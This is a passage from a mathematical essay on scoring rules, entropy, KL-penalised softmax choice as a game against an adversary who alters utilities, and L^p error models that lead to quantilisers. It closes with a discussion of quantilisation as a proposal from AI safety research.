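| 1 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the linear rule fails in the same way for forecasts of continuous quantities, where it leads forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely.

### Entropy as the lowest expected loss

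Once the forecaster has stated q, the two charges are fixed numbers. Her expected loss is therefore a straight line in p, with height S(dry, q) at p = 0 and S(rain, q) at p = 1. Under the logarithmic rule, a statement of 0.5 gives a flat line at 0.693, and a statement of 0.9 gives a line that falls from 2.303 to 0.105. She can have any of these lines, and at her own p she wants the lowest. The loss she can then expect is

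H(p) = min over q of S(p, q).

H is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, and a worst case over utility functions is concave for the same reason. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call H the generalised entropy of the scoring rule. For the logarithmic rule it is the Shannon entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and for the Brier rule it is 2p(1 − p). Both are zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at p = ½, where they equal 0.693 and 0.5 respectively.

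In the earlier construction, an adversary picked the line and the decision-maker picked the position along the axis. Here the forecaster picks the line, and the position is her belief, which she does not choose. The curves can still be almost the same. For example, the arch p − 2(p − ½)² is the Brier entropy plus the straight line p − ½. Its tangent at t assigned A and B utilities equal to the Brier losses for a forecast of t, plus ½ for A and minus ½ for B.

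Under a proper rule the line for statement q touches H at p = q, because a forecaster who believes q can do no better than to state it. Anyone who knows the curve can therefore recover the charges from its tangents:

S(rain, q) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q), S(dry, q) = H(q) − qH′(q),

where H′(q) is the slope of H at q. For H(q) = 2q(1 − q), the slope is 2 − 4q and the formulas give back 2(1 − q)² and 2q². Any other concave curve can serve as a starting point. If it has a corner, any supporting line there will do, and the resulting rule is strictly proper exactly when the curve is strictly concave. Gneiting and Raftery count rewards instead of losses, so their entropies are convex and their lines lie below the curve, but the theorem is the same.

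According to Border, McCarthy stated the result in 1956 without proof. In 1971, Savage gave his own version, and Hendrickson and Buehler's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 article with the complete characterisation.

Decision problems other than forecasting also have entropies. Suppose someone must guess "rain" or "dry" and loses 1 if wrong. If the probability of rain is p, the guess "rain" has an expected loss of 1 − p and the guess "dry" has an expected loss of p. The entropy is the smaller of the two, which rises linearly to a peak at p = ½ and then falls linearly. If the task is to estimate a number under squared-error loss, the best estimate is the mean and the entropy is the variance. Grünwald and Dawid turn almost any such problem into a proper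 scoring rule by giving a forecaster who states q the loss from the act that is best under q. A forecaster who believes p then has no reason to state anything else, since no act has a lower expected loss under p than the one chosen for it.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, measure the uncertainty of a belief by how much worse off a decision-maker with that belief is than one who knows everything. They find that every concave function that is zero at certainty measures uncertainty in this way for some decision problem.

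### KL divergence as excess log loss

A forecaster who believes p but states q expects to lose more than H(p). Under the logarithmic rule, with any number of possible events x, the excess is

S(p, q) − S(p, p) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) = KL(p‖q).

On the graph for two events, this excess is the gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q. Under the logarithmic rule, stating 0.9 when the probability is 0.7 raises the expected loss by 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154, while stating 0.7 when the probability is 0.9 raises it by only 0.116. Under the Brier rule the excess is 2(q − p)², which is the same in both directions.

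The KL penalty is also an entropy of this kind. Suppose a forecaster who states q has loss −log(q(x)/ν(x)), so that stating the reference distribution ν always gives zero loss. If x has distribution μ, she minimises her expected loss by stating μ, and Grünwald and Dawid note that the minimum is −KL(μ‖ν). Expected utility minus (1/β) KL(μ‖ν) is therefore a linear function of μ plus 1/β times a concave entropy.

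### Proportional betting

Logarithms also favour spreading when a gambler divides money among outcomes. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who bets again and again and reinvests everything. He stakes a fraction a(x) of his capital on each outcome x, and a dollar on x returns o(x) dollars if x occurs. Each bet therefore multiplies his capital by a(x)o(x) for whichever x occurs. Over a long run of independent bets, the logarithm of his capital grows at an average rate per bet of

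Σ p(x) log a(x) + Σ p(x) log o(x).

Only the first sum depends on the stakes, and it is the negative of the expected log loss from stating a when p is true. The best stakes are therefore a(x) = p(x), whatever the odds.

Take an event with probability 0.7 and even-money odds, so that a winning dollar returns two. Staking 70% of capital on the event and 30% against it multiplies the capital by 1.4 or 0.6, for a growth rate of 0.082, or about 8.6% per bet. Staking 90% and 10% loses about 7% per bet. The two growth rates differ by 0.154, the KL divergence from the earlier example. Staking everything on the event gives the highest expected capital after one bet, 1.4 times the starting amount against 1.16 times for the 70/30 split. But anyone who keeps doing so will eventually lose it all.

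The optimum is interior because the logarithm falls without limit as a stake approaches zero. An extra dollar on outcome x raises the expected logarithm in proportion to p(x)/a(x), so it always helps to move money to an outcome with positive probability and almost no stake. At the optimum, moving money between outcomes brings no further gain, so p(x)/a(x) must be the same for all of them. Since p and a each sum to 1, a = p.

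The odds drop out only if the track takes no cut, meaning that the reciprocals 1/o(x) add up to 1. Betting money in proportion to those reciprocals is then equivalent to holding it back, since the bets return exactly what the gambler put in. If the track takes a cut, the gambler in Kelly's solution keeps some capital out of the betting and may still bet on some outcomes with negative expected gain.

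Kelly used the logarithm because the logarithms of successive gains add up, which allows the law of large numbers to apply. He insisted that it had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. If the gambler can bet one dollar a week but cannot reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected return. Kelly also acknowledged that if play stops after a set number of bets, the best stakes depend on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. His proof that the proportional gambler eventually takes the lead covers only rivals who also divide their money the same way every time.

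### Spreading a stake and tossing a coin

When the gambler splits his money 70:30, he places both bets for certain, so his choice is not randomised. It would be randomised if he tossed a coin weighted 70:30 and staked everything on the outcome it selected, but he would then have a 42% chance of losing all his money on the first bet.

Grünwald and Dawid treat quoting a distribution as "a simple act in its own right". If a forecaster believes 0.7 and states 0.7, her expected Brier loss is 0.42. If she instead states 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, her expected Brier loss is 0.84 and her expected log loss is infinite. When p is known, randomising cannot lower an expected loss, just as it cannot raise an expected utility, and under a strictly proper rule it always raises the expected loss.

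The expected logarithm of the stakes is strictly concave in *a*, so mathematically it is an objective over distributions like those in the previous section, and it also equals a worst case over utility functions. But *a* describes how to divide money, not how to choose at random. An interior optimum for a divisible quantity such as a stake is therefore no reason to randomise between indivisible options.

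### Maximum entropy as the worst-case forecast

Suppose the forecaster knows only that the true distribution lies in some set Γ. They could choose the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss over Γ, or they could adopt the member of Γ with the highest entropy, as the physicist Edwin Jaynes advocated. Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that the two choices agree for log loss under broad conditions, and Grünwald and Dawid extended the result to other losses.

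For finitely many events and log loss, the proof is short. Let Γ be closed and convex, let p* be its member with the highest entropy, and let p be any other member. Because Γ is convex, it contains every mixture of p* and p. Moving a little way from p* towards p therefore cannot raise the entropy, so the tangent to H at p* cannot rise in that direction either. The height of that tangent is the expected loss from stating p*, and hence

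S(p, p*) ≤ S(p*, p*) = H(p*).

The expected loss from stating p* is therefore at most H(p*), whichever distribution in Γ is true. Any other forecast has an expected loss above H(p*) if p* is true, so p* has the smallest worst-case expected loss. The pair (p*, p*) is a saddle point of the game between the forecaster and an adversary who picks the true distribution from Γ. The best forecast lies in Γ even though the forecaster may state a distribution outside it.

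Suppose the probability of rain, p, is between 0.6 and 0.9. Entropy falls as p moves away from ½, so the maximum-entropy probability in this interval is 0.6. The table gives the expected log loss of four forecasts in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each loss is linear in p, so its worst case is at one end of the interval.

| Stated probability of rain | Loss if p = 0.6 | Loss if p = 0.9 | Worst case |
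|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| 0.75 | 0.727 | 0.398 | 0.727 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.325 | 0.984 |

Stating 0.6 guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.673, and no other statement guarantees as little. The criterion picks 0.6 because rain is hardest to predict there among the possible values of p, not because 0.6 is the best estimate. Even a forecaster who knew that p was 0.6 would expect to lose 0.673. Grünwald and Dawid remark that in many problems it is more natural to minimise the worst excess loss, which for log loss is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the stated one. In this example that criterion gives a forecast of about 0.76, with an excess of at most 0.064, whereas the excess from stating 0.6 can reach 0.226. Anyone who justifies maximum entropy by the worst case has therefore already chosen to judge forecasts by total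 loss rather than excess loss. Grünwald and Dawid do not take a side, but they warn that all minimax rules have problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

The proof requires Γ to be convex. If the forecaster knows that the probability of rain is either 0.1 or 0.9, Γ has two members, each with an entropy of 0.325. Yet stating 0.9 when the truth is 0.1 gives an expected loss of 2.083, as does stating 0.1 when the truth is 0.9. Stating 0.5 gives the best guarantee, an expected loss of 0.693 either way, but 0.5 is not in Γ. Maximising entropy finds this forecast only if Γ is first extended to the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The extension does not change any forecast's worst case, because expected loss is linear in the true probability and so is highest at an endpoint. With infinitely many events, the result can fail in other ways. The most direct of Grünwald and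 Dawid's general theorems requires losses that are bounded above, which log loss is not. They cover log loss with other theorems, whose conditions include, for example, an entropy that is smooth at its maximum.

Sets of distributions defined by fixing an average are always convex, and statisticians have used maximum entropy most often on such sets. Suppose a quantity can be 2, 1 or 0, and the forecaster knows only that its mean is 4/3. The maximum-entropy distribution has probabilities proportional to r², r and 1 for some number r. Matching the mean gives r ≈ 1.686 and probabilities of about 0.514, 0.305 and 0.181. The log loss from stating this distribution is linear in the quantity, so its expected value depends only on the mean. The expected loss is therefore 1.013 nats whichever distribution in the set the adversary chooses.

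Finding the maximum-entropy distribution does not always identify the act to take. In the guessing game, suppose the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1. Entropy is highest at ½, where both guesses, and any randomisation between them, have an expected loss of ½. But guessing "rain" for certain loses 1 if the true probability is 0, as does guessing "dry" if it is 1. Only an even coin toss keeps the expected loss at ½ whatever the probability. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster facing the same ignorance states ½ and does not need to randomise.

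## The KL penalty as an adversary who changes the utilities

Probabilities proportional to r², r and 1, like those of the maximum-entropy forecast, also appear when a decision-maker chooses among A, B and C, with estimated utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and pays a KL penalty for departing from the even reference distribution. Write U for her estimate of the utilities, and let β be positive. Her objective is

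F(μ) = μ(U) − (1/β) KL(μ‖ν),

and at its maximum r equals exp(β).

### The softmax solution

Let Z be the average of exp(βU) under ν, and let π be the distribution that reweights ν by exp(βU):

Z = Σ ν(x) exp(βU(x)), π(x) = ν(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z.

Taking logarithms of the second formula gives U(x) = (1/β) log Z + (1/β) log(π(x)/ν(x)). If we average this under μ and subtract the penalty, ν cancels and leaves

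F(μ) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(μ‖π).

The last term is zero when μ = π and lowers the score otherwise. So π is the only optimum, and its score is (1/β) log Z. Any other distribution falls short of this by 1/β times its KL divergence from π.

At β = 1, the exponentials of the three utilities are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average of the exponentials is 3.702, so the value of the problem is log 3.702 = 1.309, which is the expected utility of 1.575 minus a penalty of 0.266. The earlier mixture of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 had a value of 1.246, and the difference of 0.063 is its KL divergence from π.

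Machine-learning researchers call π a softmax distribution. Each extra unit of estimated utility multiplies an option's odds by exp(β), so a larger β makes the choice probabilities depend more strongly on the estimates.

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utility | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 1.067 | 0.033 | 1.033 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 |
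| 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1.851 | 0.329 | 1.522 |
| 10 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00000 | 2.000 | 0.110 | 1.890 |

As β goes to 0, the penalty dominates, π approaches ν, and the value approaches the expected utility of ν, which is 1 here. For small β, the value exceeds that limit by about β/2 times the variance of U under ν. As β goes to infinity, the value approaches the highest utility among the options with positive probability under ν, and π concentrates on the best of these options, with ties sharing the probability in proportion to ν. The value converges quickly, falling short of this upper limit by at most (1/β) log(1/ν(x*)), which is the penalty for choosing a best option x* with certainty.

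Ortega and Lee (2014) give the same solution and limits in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, and also allow β to be negative. The expression (1/β) log Z then becomes a soft minimum, which equals 0.691 in the example at β = −1 and approaches the lowest utility as β goes to minus infinity. They use the full range of β to describe environments that are hostile, indifferent or cooperative. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, treat the penalty as a limit on how much information an agent can process, but when β is positive, the penalty can also be interpreted exactly as a game against an adversary.

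### From the penalty to a set of utility functions

The formula for the best score can be turned round to give a formula for the divergence. Replace βU with an arbitrary function g on the options. The softmax result then states that μ(g) − KL(μ‖ν) is never more than the logarithm of the ν-average of exp(g). Rearranging,

KL(μ‖ν) ≥ μ(g) − log Σ ν(x) exp(g(x)).

The two sides are equal when g(x) = log(μ(x)/ν(x)), because μ(g) is then the KL divergence and the sum is 1. The divergence is therefore the maximum of the right side over all functions g. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

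Now let V be some other utility function, and put g = β(U − V). The inequality becomes

μ(V) + (1/β) log Σ ν(x) exp(β(U(x) − V(x))) ≥ F(μ).

If the sum is at most 1, its logarithm is zero or negative, so μ(V) alone is at least F(μ). The function

V(x) = U(x) − (1/β) log(μ(x)/ν(x))

makes the sum exactly 1 and μ(V) exactly F(μ). Maximising the penalised objective is therefore the same as maximising expected utility against an adversary who sees μ and picks the worst V that satisfies

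Σ ν(x) exp(β(U(x) − V(x))) ≤ 1.

If μ leaves out an option that ν can select, the adversary can only approach F(μ), as with the half-circle earlier.

The condition does not involve μ, so the adversary chooses from the same set whatever the decision-maker does. This is the largest set that works, because if V violates the condition, applying the softmax result to U − V produces a distribution μ for which μ(V) is below F(μ). The condition therefore describes exactly the robust set that the general representation theorem assigns to this objective.

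Ortega and Lee had most of this in 2014, with a price in place of a limit. Their adversary subtracts a cost C(x) from the utility of each option and pays for doing so, and the decision-maker maximises

min over C of Σ μ(x)(U(x) − C(x)) + Σ ν(x) exp(βC(x)).

The price rises exponentially with the cost, and the adversary's best reply is C(x) = (1/β) log(μ(x)/(βν(x))). This is the change in utility derived above, except that the β inside the logarithm shifts every cost by the same amount. The shift is zero at β = 1. The value of their game also differs from F by a constant. In the running example at β = 1, the value is 2.309, while F is 1.309. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) remove these constants and prove that the limit on the sum can replace the price. They derive this result from convex conjugates, which describe a curve by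 its tangents, and extend it to sequences of decisions.

### What the adversary can afford

U(x) − V(x) is how much the estimate overstates the worth of option x. An accurate estimate contributes exp(0) = 1 to the average, an overestimate contributes more than 1, and an underestimate contributes less. The adversary therefore has to offset lowering one option by raising another. Suppose that, in the running example at β = 1, he lowers A and raises B and C by equal amounts.

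| Cut in the utility of A | Rise needed in B and in C |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.392 |
| 1 | 1.960 |
| 1.09 | 4.353 |

If the adversary cuts A's utility slightly, it must raise those of B and C by about half the cut each. Larger cuts require disproportionately larger rises, and no rise in B and C can offset a cut of log 3 = 1.099 in A. The cut to any option x must stay below (1/β) log(1/ν(x)) if ν also gives positive probability to another option. At β = 1, an option with probability 0.01 under ν can lose almost 4.6, so the adversary can cut utilities most for options that are rare under the reference distribution.

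This answers a question that Diffractor left open in the post on infrafunctions, about what sort of uncertainty about a utility function would lead an agent to apply a softmax to it. The agent must think that its estimate could be wrong in any way that keeps the ν-average of exp(β × overestimate) at or below 1, and otherwise have no view about which errors are likely. It follows that the options whose utility is overestimated by t or more have a combined ν-probability of at most exp(−βt). For overestimates of 3 or more, this limit is about 5% at β = 1 and 0.25% at β = 2. Choosing β is therefore a claim about how fast the probability of large overestimates falls as their size grows. The condition also requires underestimates large enough to bring the average down to 1.

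Brekelmans and colleagues plot the adversary's set for a choice between two actions with estimated rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. Each axis shows the true reward of one action, so each point is a possible reward function, and the set is the region above and to the right of a curve through the estimate. Under a strong penalty, the curve is almost a straight line, and the set contains nearly every reward function that makes the reference distribution worth at least its estimated value. Under a weak penalty, the curve is close to a right angle with its corner at the estimate, and the adversary can hardly lower either reward.

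The curve also gives the softmax probabilities. Where it crosses the diagonal, actions A and B have equal rewards and its slope is −π(A)/π(B).

| β | Probabilities of the two actions | Common reward on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507, 0.493 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.574, 0.426 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.953, 0.047 | 1.036 |

These figures assume an even reference distribution. At β = 10, the adversary must raise the second action's reward by about 20 units for each unit he takes from the first, for small changes near the diagonal. When the decision-maker favours the first action by 20 to 1, the adversary gains nothing from such a trade. A weaker penalty gives the decision-maker a higher guaranteed reward, but against fewer reward functions.

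### Why the decision-maker ends up indifferent

The worst utility function for a distribution μ lowers the utility of option x by (1/β) log(μ(x)/ν(x)), so options that μ selects more often than ν does lose utility and those it selects less often gain it. For example, if μ gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the altered utilities at β = 1 are 1.595, 1 and 0.693. Their expected value under μ is 1.246, which matches the penalised score. A still has the highest altered utility, which suggests that the mixture should have given it more probability.

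Against the softmax distribution, the worst utility function is flat, as it was at the peak of the arch:

U(x) − (1/β) log(π(x)/ν(x)) = (1/β) log Z.

In the running example, the adversary takes 0.691 from A and adds 0.309 to B and 1.309 to C, so all three are worth 1.309. This uses up his allowance, because the exponentials of the amounts he subtracts (0.691, −0.309 and −1.309) average 1.

Ortega and Lee prove this indifference by contradiction. If some option were worse than the others after the adversary's changes, the decision-maker would never choose it. The adversary would then gain by making it as attractive as possible, since raising the utility of an option that is never chosen does him no harm and reduces the penalty he incurs. But that would make the option better than all the others, which contradicts the assumption that it was worse. They compare the result to a property of Nash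 equilibria, in which each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent among the options the other randomises over.

Brekelmans and colleagues use indifference to check whether a distribution is optimal, because under a KL penalty it fails for every distribution except the softmax. Under other penalties, indifference can fail even at an optimum. In one of their examples, a squared penalty gives the second of two actions zero probability and a lower altered reward than the first, much as it did with C earlier. This never happens under a KL penalty with finite utilities, because the softmax gives positive probability to every option that ν can select.

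### The guarantee

For every V in the set and every distribution μ, the expected value of V under μ is at least F(μ). The softmax distribution has the highest such lower bound, 1.309 in the running example. The table compares the softmax distribution with choosing A for certain and with the reference distribution, at β = 1.

| True utilities of A, B, C | A for certain | Softmax | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
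| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.575 | 1 |
| 1.309, 1.309, 1.309 | 1.309 | 1.309 | 1.309 |
| 1, 2.960, 1.960 | 1 | 1.566 | 1.973 |
| Worst case over the whole set | 0.901 | 1.309 | 1 |

Compared with the pure choice, the softmax has 0.425 less expected utility if the estimate is correct and 0.566 more in the third row. Brekelmans and colleagues describe the guarantee as a form of zero-shot generalisation, meaning that a policy trained on one reward function still performs acceptably on others without further training. Acceptable performance here means scoring no worse than the penalised score on the original rewards, which may be low.

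The guarantee doesn't cover every moderate error. Lowering the utility of one or more options without raising any always takes V outside the set, since no exponential is below 1 and at least one is above it. Even subtracting 0.1 from all three utilities does this, although it doesn't change which option is best. A particular distribution may still reach its floor under such errors. If the estimate overstates only A, and by at most 0.400, the softmax still reaches its floor of 1.309.

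There is also a version of the guarantee for errors of any kind. Let

K = (1/β) log Σ ν(x) exp(β(U(x) − V(x))).

Adding K to every utility in V gives a function on the boundary of the set, so the expected value of V under μ is at least F(μ) − K. Suppose that A is really worth 0, while the estimates for B and C are correct. Then K = 1.141, and the softmax distribution's expected utility is at least 1.309 − 1.141 = 0.168. Its actual expected utility is 0.245, compared with 0 for choosing A for certain. The lower bound thus falls gradually as the errors grow, but it can fall a long way when the estimate badly overstates the value of an option that the softmax often selects.

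### Perturbed utility in economics

Economists reached the same class of objectives by studying people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) models such a person as maximising expected utility plus a nonlinear function of the choice probabilities, called a perturbation. The KL penalty is one such function. The paper gives two conditions on choice probabilities, each of which characterises this behaviour. One generalises the acyclicity condition of revealed preference theory, which rules out choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

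The other generalises the psychologist Duncan Luce's condition that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Softmax choice satisfies Luce's condition if the reference distribution keeps its proportions when the menu changes. In the running example, the odds of A against B are 2.718 to 1. If C is removed and ν becomes an even split between A and B, their probabilities become 0.731 and 0.269, and the odds stay the same. With other perturbations, the odds can vary with the menu.

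Fudenberg and colleagues also show that perturbed utility corresponds to a form of ambiguity aversion in an agent who is uncertain about her true utility. This is the economic counterpart of the adversary in Ortega and Lee's paper, and it also applies to penalties other than KL. However, we cannot tell from choice data whether such uncertainty is the cause, because an agent who maximises the same objective for another reason makes the same choices.

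Game theorists had a different reason to use perturbed utility, as Fudenberg and colleagues recount. In 1995 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a player who repeatedly maximises perturbed utility against an opponent's past moves earns a long-run average payoff at least as good as that of the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour. Here randomising helps against an opponent whose future moves are unknown, even if the player knows her own payoffs exactly.

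### An entropy bonus gives the same choice but another adversary

Many reinforcement-learning methods reward randomness by adding 1/β times the Shannon entropy, H(μ) = −Σ μ(x) log μ(x), instead of subtracting a KL penalty. If ν is uniform over n options, then KL(μ‖ν) = log n − H(μ). The two objectives therefore differ only by the constant (1/β) log n, and the same distribution maximises both. In the running example at β = 1, its probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

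The constant does affect the value, which rises from 1.309 to 2.408. This is more than the utility of the best option, so it cannot be a guarantee about the estimated utilities. The adversary's condition becomes

Σ exp(β(U(x) − V(x))) ≤ 1,

without the weights ν(x). Since the terms are positive and add up to at most 1, none of them can exceed 1, and so V(x) is never below U(x). This adversary can only raise utilities. Against the softmax he adds 0.408 to A, 1.408 to B and 2.408 to C, so that each is worth 2.408. The original estimate is not in his set, because the sum for it is 3.

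Brekelmans and colleagues find that this explains a puzzling conclusion by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine, who had argued that a stronger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust. The set for the entropy bonus does shrink as the bonus gets stronger. At β = 0.1, its worst case against the softmax makes every option worth 12.0, although no estimate is above 2. The KL set, by contrast, always contains the estimate and grows as the penalty gets stronger.

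The two guarantees are mathematically equivalent. Subtracting (1/β) log n from every utility function in the entropy set gives the KL set, and subtracting it from 2.408 gives 1.309. In practice, though, the KL form is the natural choice for someone worried about errors in an estimate, because its set contains the estimate and functions on both sides of it.

The KL penalty also handles duplicate options better than the entropy bonus does. If C appears twice on the list, the entropy bonus treats the two entries as separate options, and the probability of A falls from 0.665 to 0.610. With a KL penalty, one can divide C's reference probability between the two entries, and the probability of A doesn't change.

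### Intervals that depend on the choice

Even with the KL penalty and its constant fixed, there is more than one way to describe the adversary. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, let him change the reward of each action separately, within an interval. For a single decision at β = 1, their condition is

V(x) ≥ U(x) − log(μ(x)/ν(x)) for every option x.

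The adversary does best by lowering every option's utility to the bottom of its interval, which gives the same worst utility function as before and so the same penalised score. He no longer has to raise some utilities to lower others, but the intervals now depend on μ. Derman and colleagues explain that this is because the penalty depends on the whole policy rather than on each action separately.

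For the softmax in the running example, the interval set contains the functions that assign at least 1.309 to each of A, B and C. All of these belong to the KL set, which is larger, as Brekelmans and colleagues point out. The KL set also contains the original estimate, which the interval set excludes because B and C are worth less than 1.309. Any V for which the average in the KL condition is exactly 1 is the worst case for the distribution ν(x) exp(β(U(x) − V(x))), so it belongs to that distribution's interval set. For example, the utilities 1, 2.960 and 1.960 are the worst case for probabilities of 0.906, 0.047 and 0.047. The union of the interval sets of all distributions that give every option positive probability is therefore the whole KL set.

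The difference affects whether the decision-maker has a reason to randomise. If the intervals were fixed in advance, the worst case would be the same utility function whatever she did, and some pure choice would be optimal. Derman and colleagues make a similar observation about their general model, and note that entropy-regularised policies are random only because their intervals depend on the policy. For example, an adversary who had to keep every option at 1.309 or more would hold her to 1.309 whether she used the softmax or chose A for certain. Against the KL set, which is fixed in advance, choosing A guarantees only 0.901, so the uncertainty that this set describes does give her a reason to randomise.

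## Other penalties and the utility errors they guard against

The exponential condition behind the KL penalty is a very specific assumption about the errors in an estimate U. Someone who has checked U against experience is more likely to know the average or maximum size of its errors. Diffractor's post on infrafunctions derives the penalties that correspond to a family of such beliefs. Most of these penalties can still make the decision-maker randomise, though often over fewer options than the softmax does.

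### Errors measured by an L^p norm

If V is the true utility function, the error in the estimate is U − V. Its L^p norm, for an exponent p of at least 1, is

‖U − V‖_p = (Σ ν(x) |U(x) − V(x)|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the norm is the average size of the error when the option is drawn from ν. With p = 2, it is the root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily. The L^∞ norm is the size of the largest error on any option with positive probability under ν. In the running example, ν gives A, B and C equal probability. If the estimate overstates the utility of A by 0.3 and is right about B and C, the norm of the error is 0.1 for p = 1, 0.173 for p = 2 and 0.3 for p = ∞.

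Suppose the decision-maker believes that this norm is at most ε, and has no other view about the errors. The functions V that fit her belief form an L^p ball of radius ε around U. According to the post's L^p Ball Theorem, the worst expected utility of μ over the ball is

μ(U) − ε‖dμ/dν‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With finitely many options, dμ/dν is the ratio w(x) = μ(x)/ν(x). For p = 1, 2 and ∞, the exponent q is ∞, 2 and 1, respectively. As with the KL penalty, the worst case is −∞ if μ gives positive probability to an option that has zero probability under ν.

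The proof uses Hölder's inequality: the ν-average of the product of two functions is at most the L^p norm of one times the L^q norm of the other. Replacing U with V lowers the expected utility of μ by

Σ μ(x)(U(x) − V(x)) = Σ ν(x) w(x)(U(x) − V(x)) ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖U − V‖_p ≤ ε‖w‖_q.

The adversary can inflict the full loss. For p above 1, the adversary lowers each option's utility by an amount proportional to w(x)^(q−1), scaled so that the norm of the error is ε. For p = 1, the adversary puts the whole error on the options with the highest ratio w(x).

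This adversary can lower one utility without raising another, so it can reduce the value of even the reference distribution, which the KL adversary cannot do. When μ = ν, every ratio is 1, so the penalty is ε.

### The threshold in the best distribution

According to the theorem, the best distribution is proportional to

ν(x) max(U(x) − b, 0)^(p−1)

for some constant b no larger than the highest utility. Options worth b or less get no probability. The post proves this part only informally, by solving the equation that must hold if shifting a little probability between two options in use brings no gain.

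For finitely many options and any p strictly between 1 and ∞, a saddle-point argument completes the proof. Let h(x) = max(U(x) − b, 0). As b falls from the highest utility, the L^p norm of h rises continuously from 0 without limit, so it equals ε at exactly one value of b. At that value, the adversary can lower every utility above b to b, and no distribution then has an expected utility above b. The distribution in the theorem selects only options with utility above b, and its expected utility under U exceeds b by Σ ν(x)h(x)^p / Σ ν(x)h(x)^(p−1). Its penalty ε‖w‖_q equals the same amount. The distribution therefore guarantees an expected utility of b, and no other distribution guarantees more.

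So the threshold b is also the best guarantee available. It is the lowest level at which the adversary can cap the utility function with an error of norm ε.

### Average error and quantilisers

With p = 1, the penalty is ε times the largest ratio μ(x)/ν(x). The power p − 1 is zero, so options above the threshold keep their relative probabilities under ν and options below it get zero probability. This is a quantiliser, a rule that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a workshop paper for the 2016 AAAI conference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her definition as a rule that picks a random action from the top n% of a distribution, sorted by expected utility.

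If s is the fraction, an option that lies entirely within the top s gets probability ν(x)/s, and an option that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. In the running example, a top-half quantiliser chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.

Taylor justified the rule with a bound on the expected value of any non-negative cost c(x) that U leaves out. The quantiliser makes no option more than 1/s times as likely as ν does, so its expected cost is at most 1/s times that of sampling from ν. This limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantiliser and 100 times for a 0.01-quantiliser.

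The cap on the ratio is also necessary, because if some option were more than 1/s times as likely as under ν, a loss on that option alone could break the bound. A quantiliser maximises estimated utility under the cap by giving the best options as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the highest-ranked. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* adds that varying the fraction s gives the best available trade-offs between estimated utility and a guarantee about everything the estimate omits.

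In the running example, an average error of ε lets the adversary take 3ε from a single option. Choosing A for certain therefore guarantees 2 − 3ε, an even mixture of A and B guarantees 1.5 − 1.5ε, and the reference distribution guarantees 1 − ε. Comparing the three gives the rule:

- for ε below 1/3, choose A;
- for ε between 1/3 and 1, choose A and B with equal probability;
- for ε above 1, keep the reference distribution.

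At ε = 1/2 the guarantees are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5. The top-half quantiliser is optimal only at ε = 1/3, where it ties with A and the even mixture. When ε is above 1, every guarantee is negative, so a decision-maker should do nothing if that option is available and known to be worth exactly 0.

With many options, the best fraction varies smoothly with ε. Suppose ν spreads the estimated utilities evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction s has an average estimated utility of 1 − s/2, and errors can lower that average by ε/s, so the best fraction is √(2ε), as long as ε is at most 1/2. Sampling from the top 10% is therefore best when the average error is 0.005, and sampling from the top 1% is best when it is 0.00005. Being ten times as selective requires an estimate a hundred times as accurate. Someone who picks a round percentage without checking her estimate is making a strong assumption about its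 accuracy.

The cost bound is also relative to ν. Taylor showed that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions under ν tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and MIRI reports that they also do badly in repeated games. Suppose a quantiliser samples from the top eighth of options in each of two unrelated decisions. No single option becomes more than 8 times as likely as under ν, but a pair of options can become 64 times as likely, which matters if only certain pairs cause harm. Quantilising once over pairs keeps the factor at 8.

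Another objection is that the rule gives up too much. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limiting how strongly an AI system optimises restricts its planning and execution uniformly, which loses too much performance for the safety it adds. In the running example at ε = 1/2, the even mixture gives up 0.5 of expected utility if the estimate is right and improves the guarantee by 0.25. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much one trusts the estimate.

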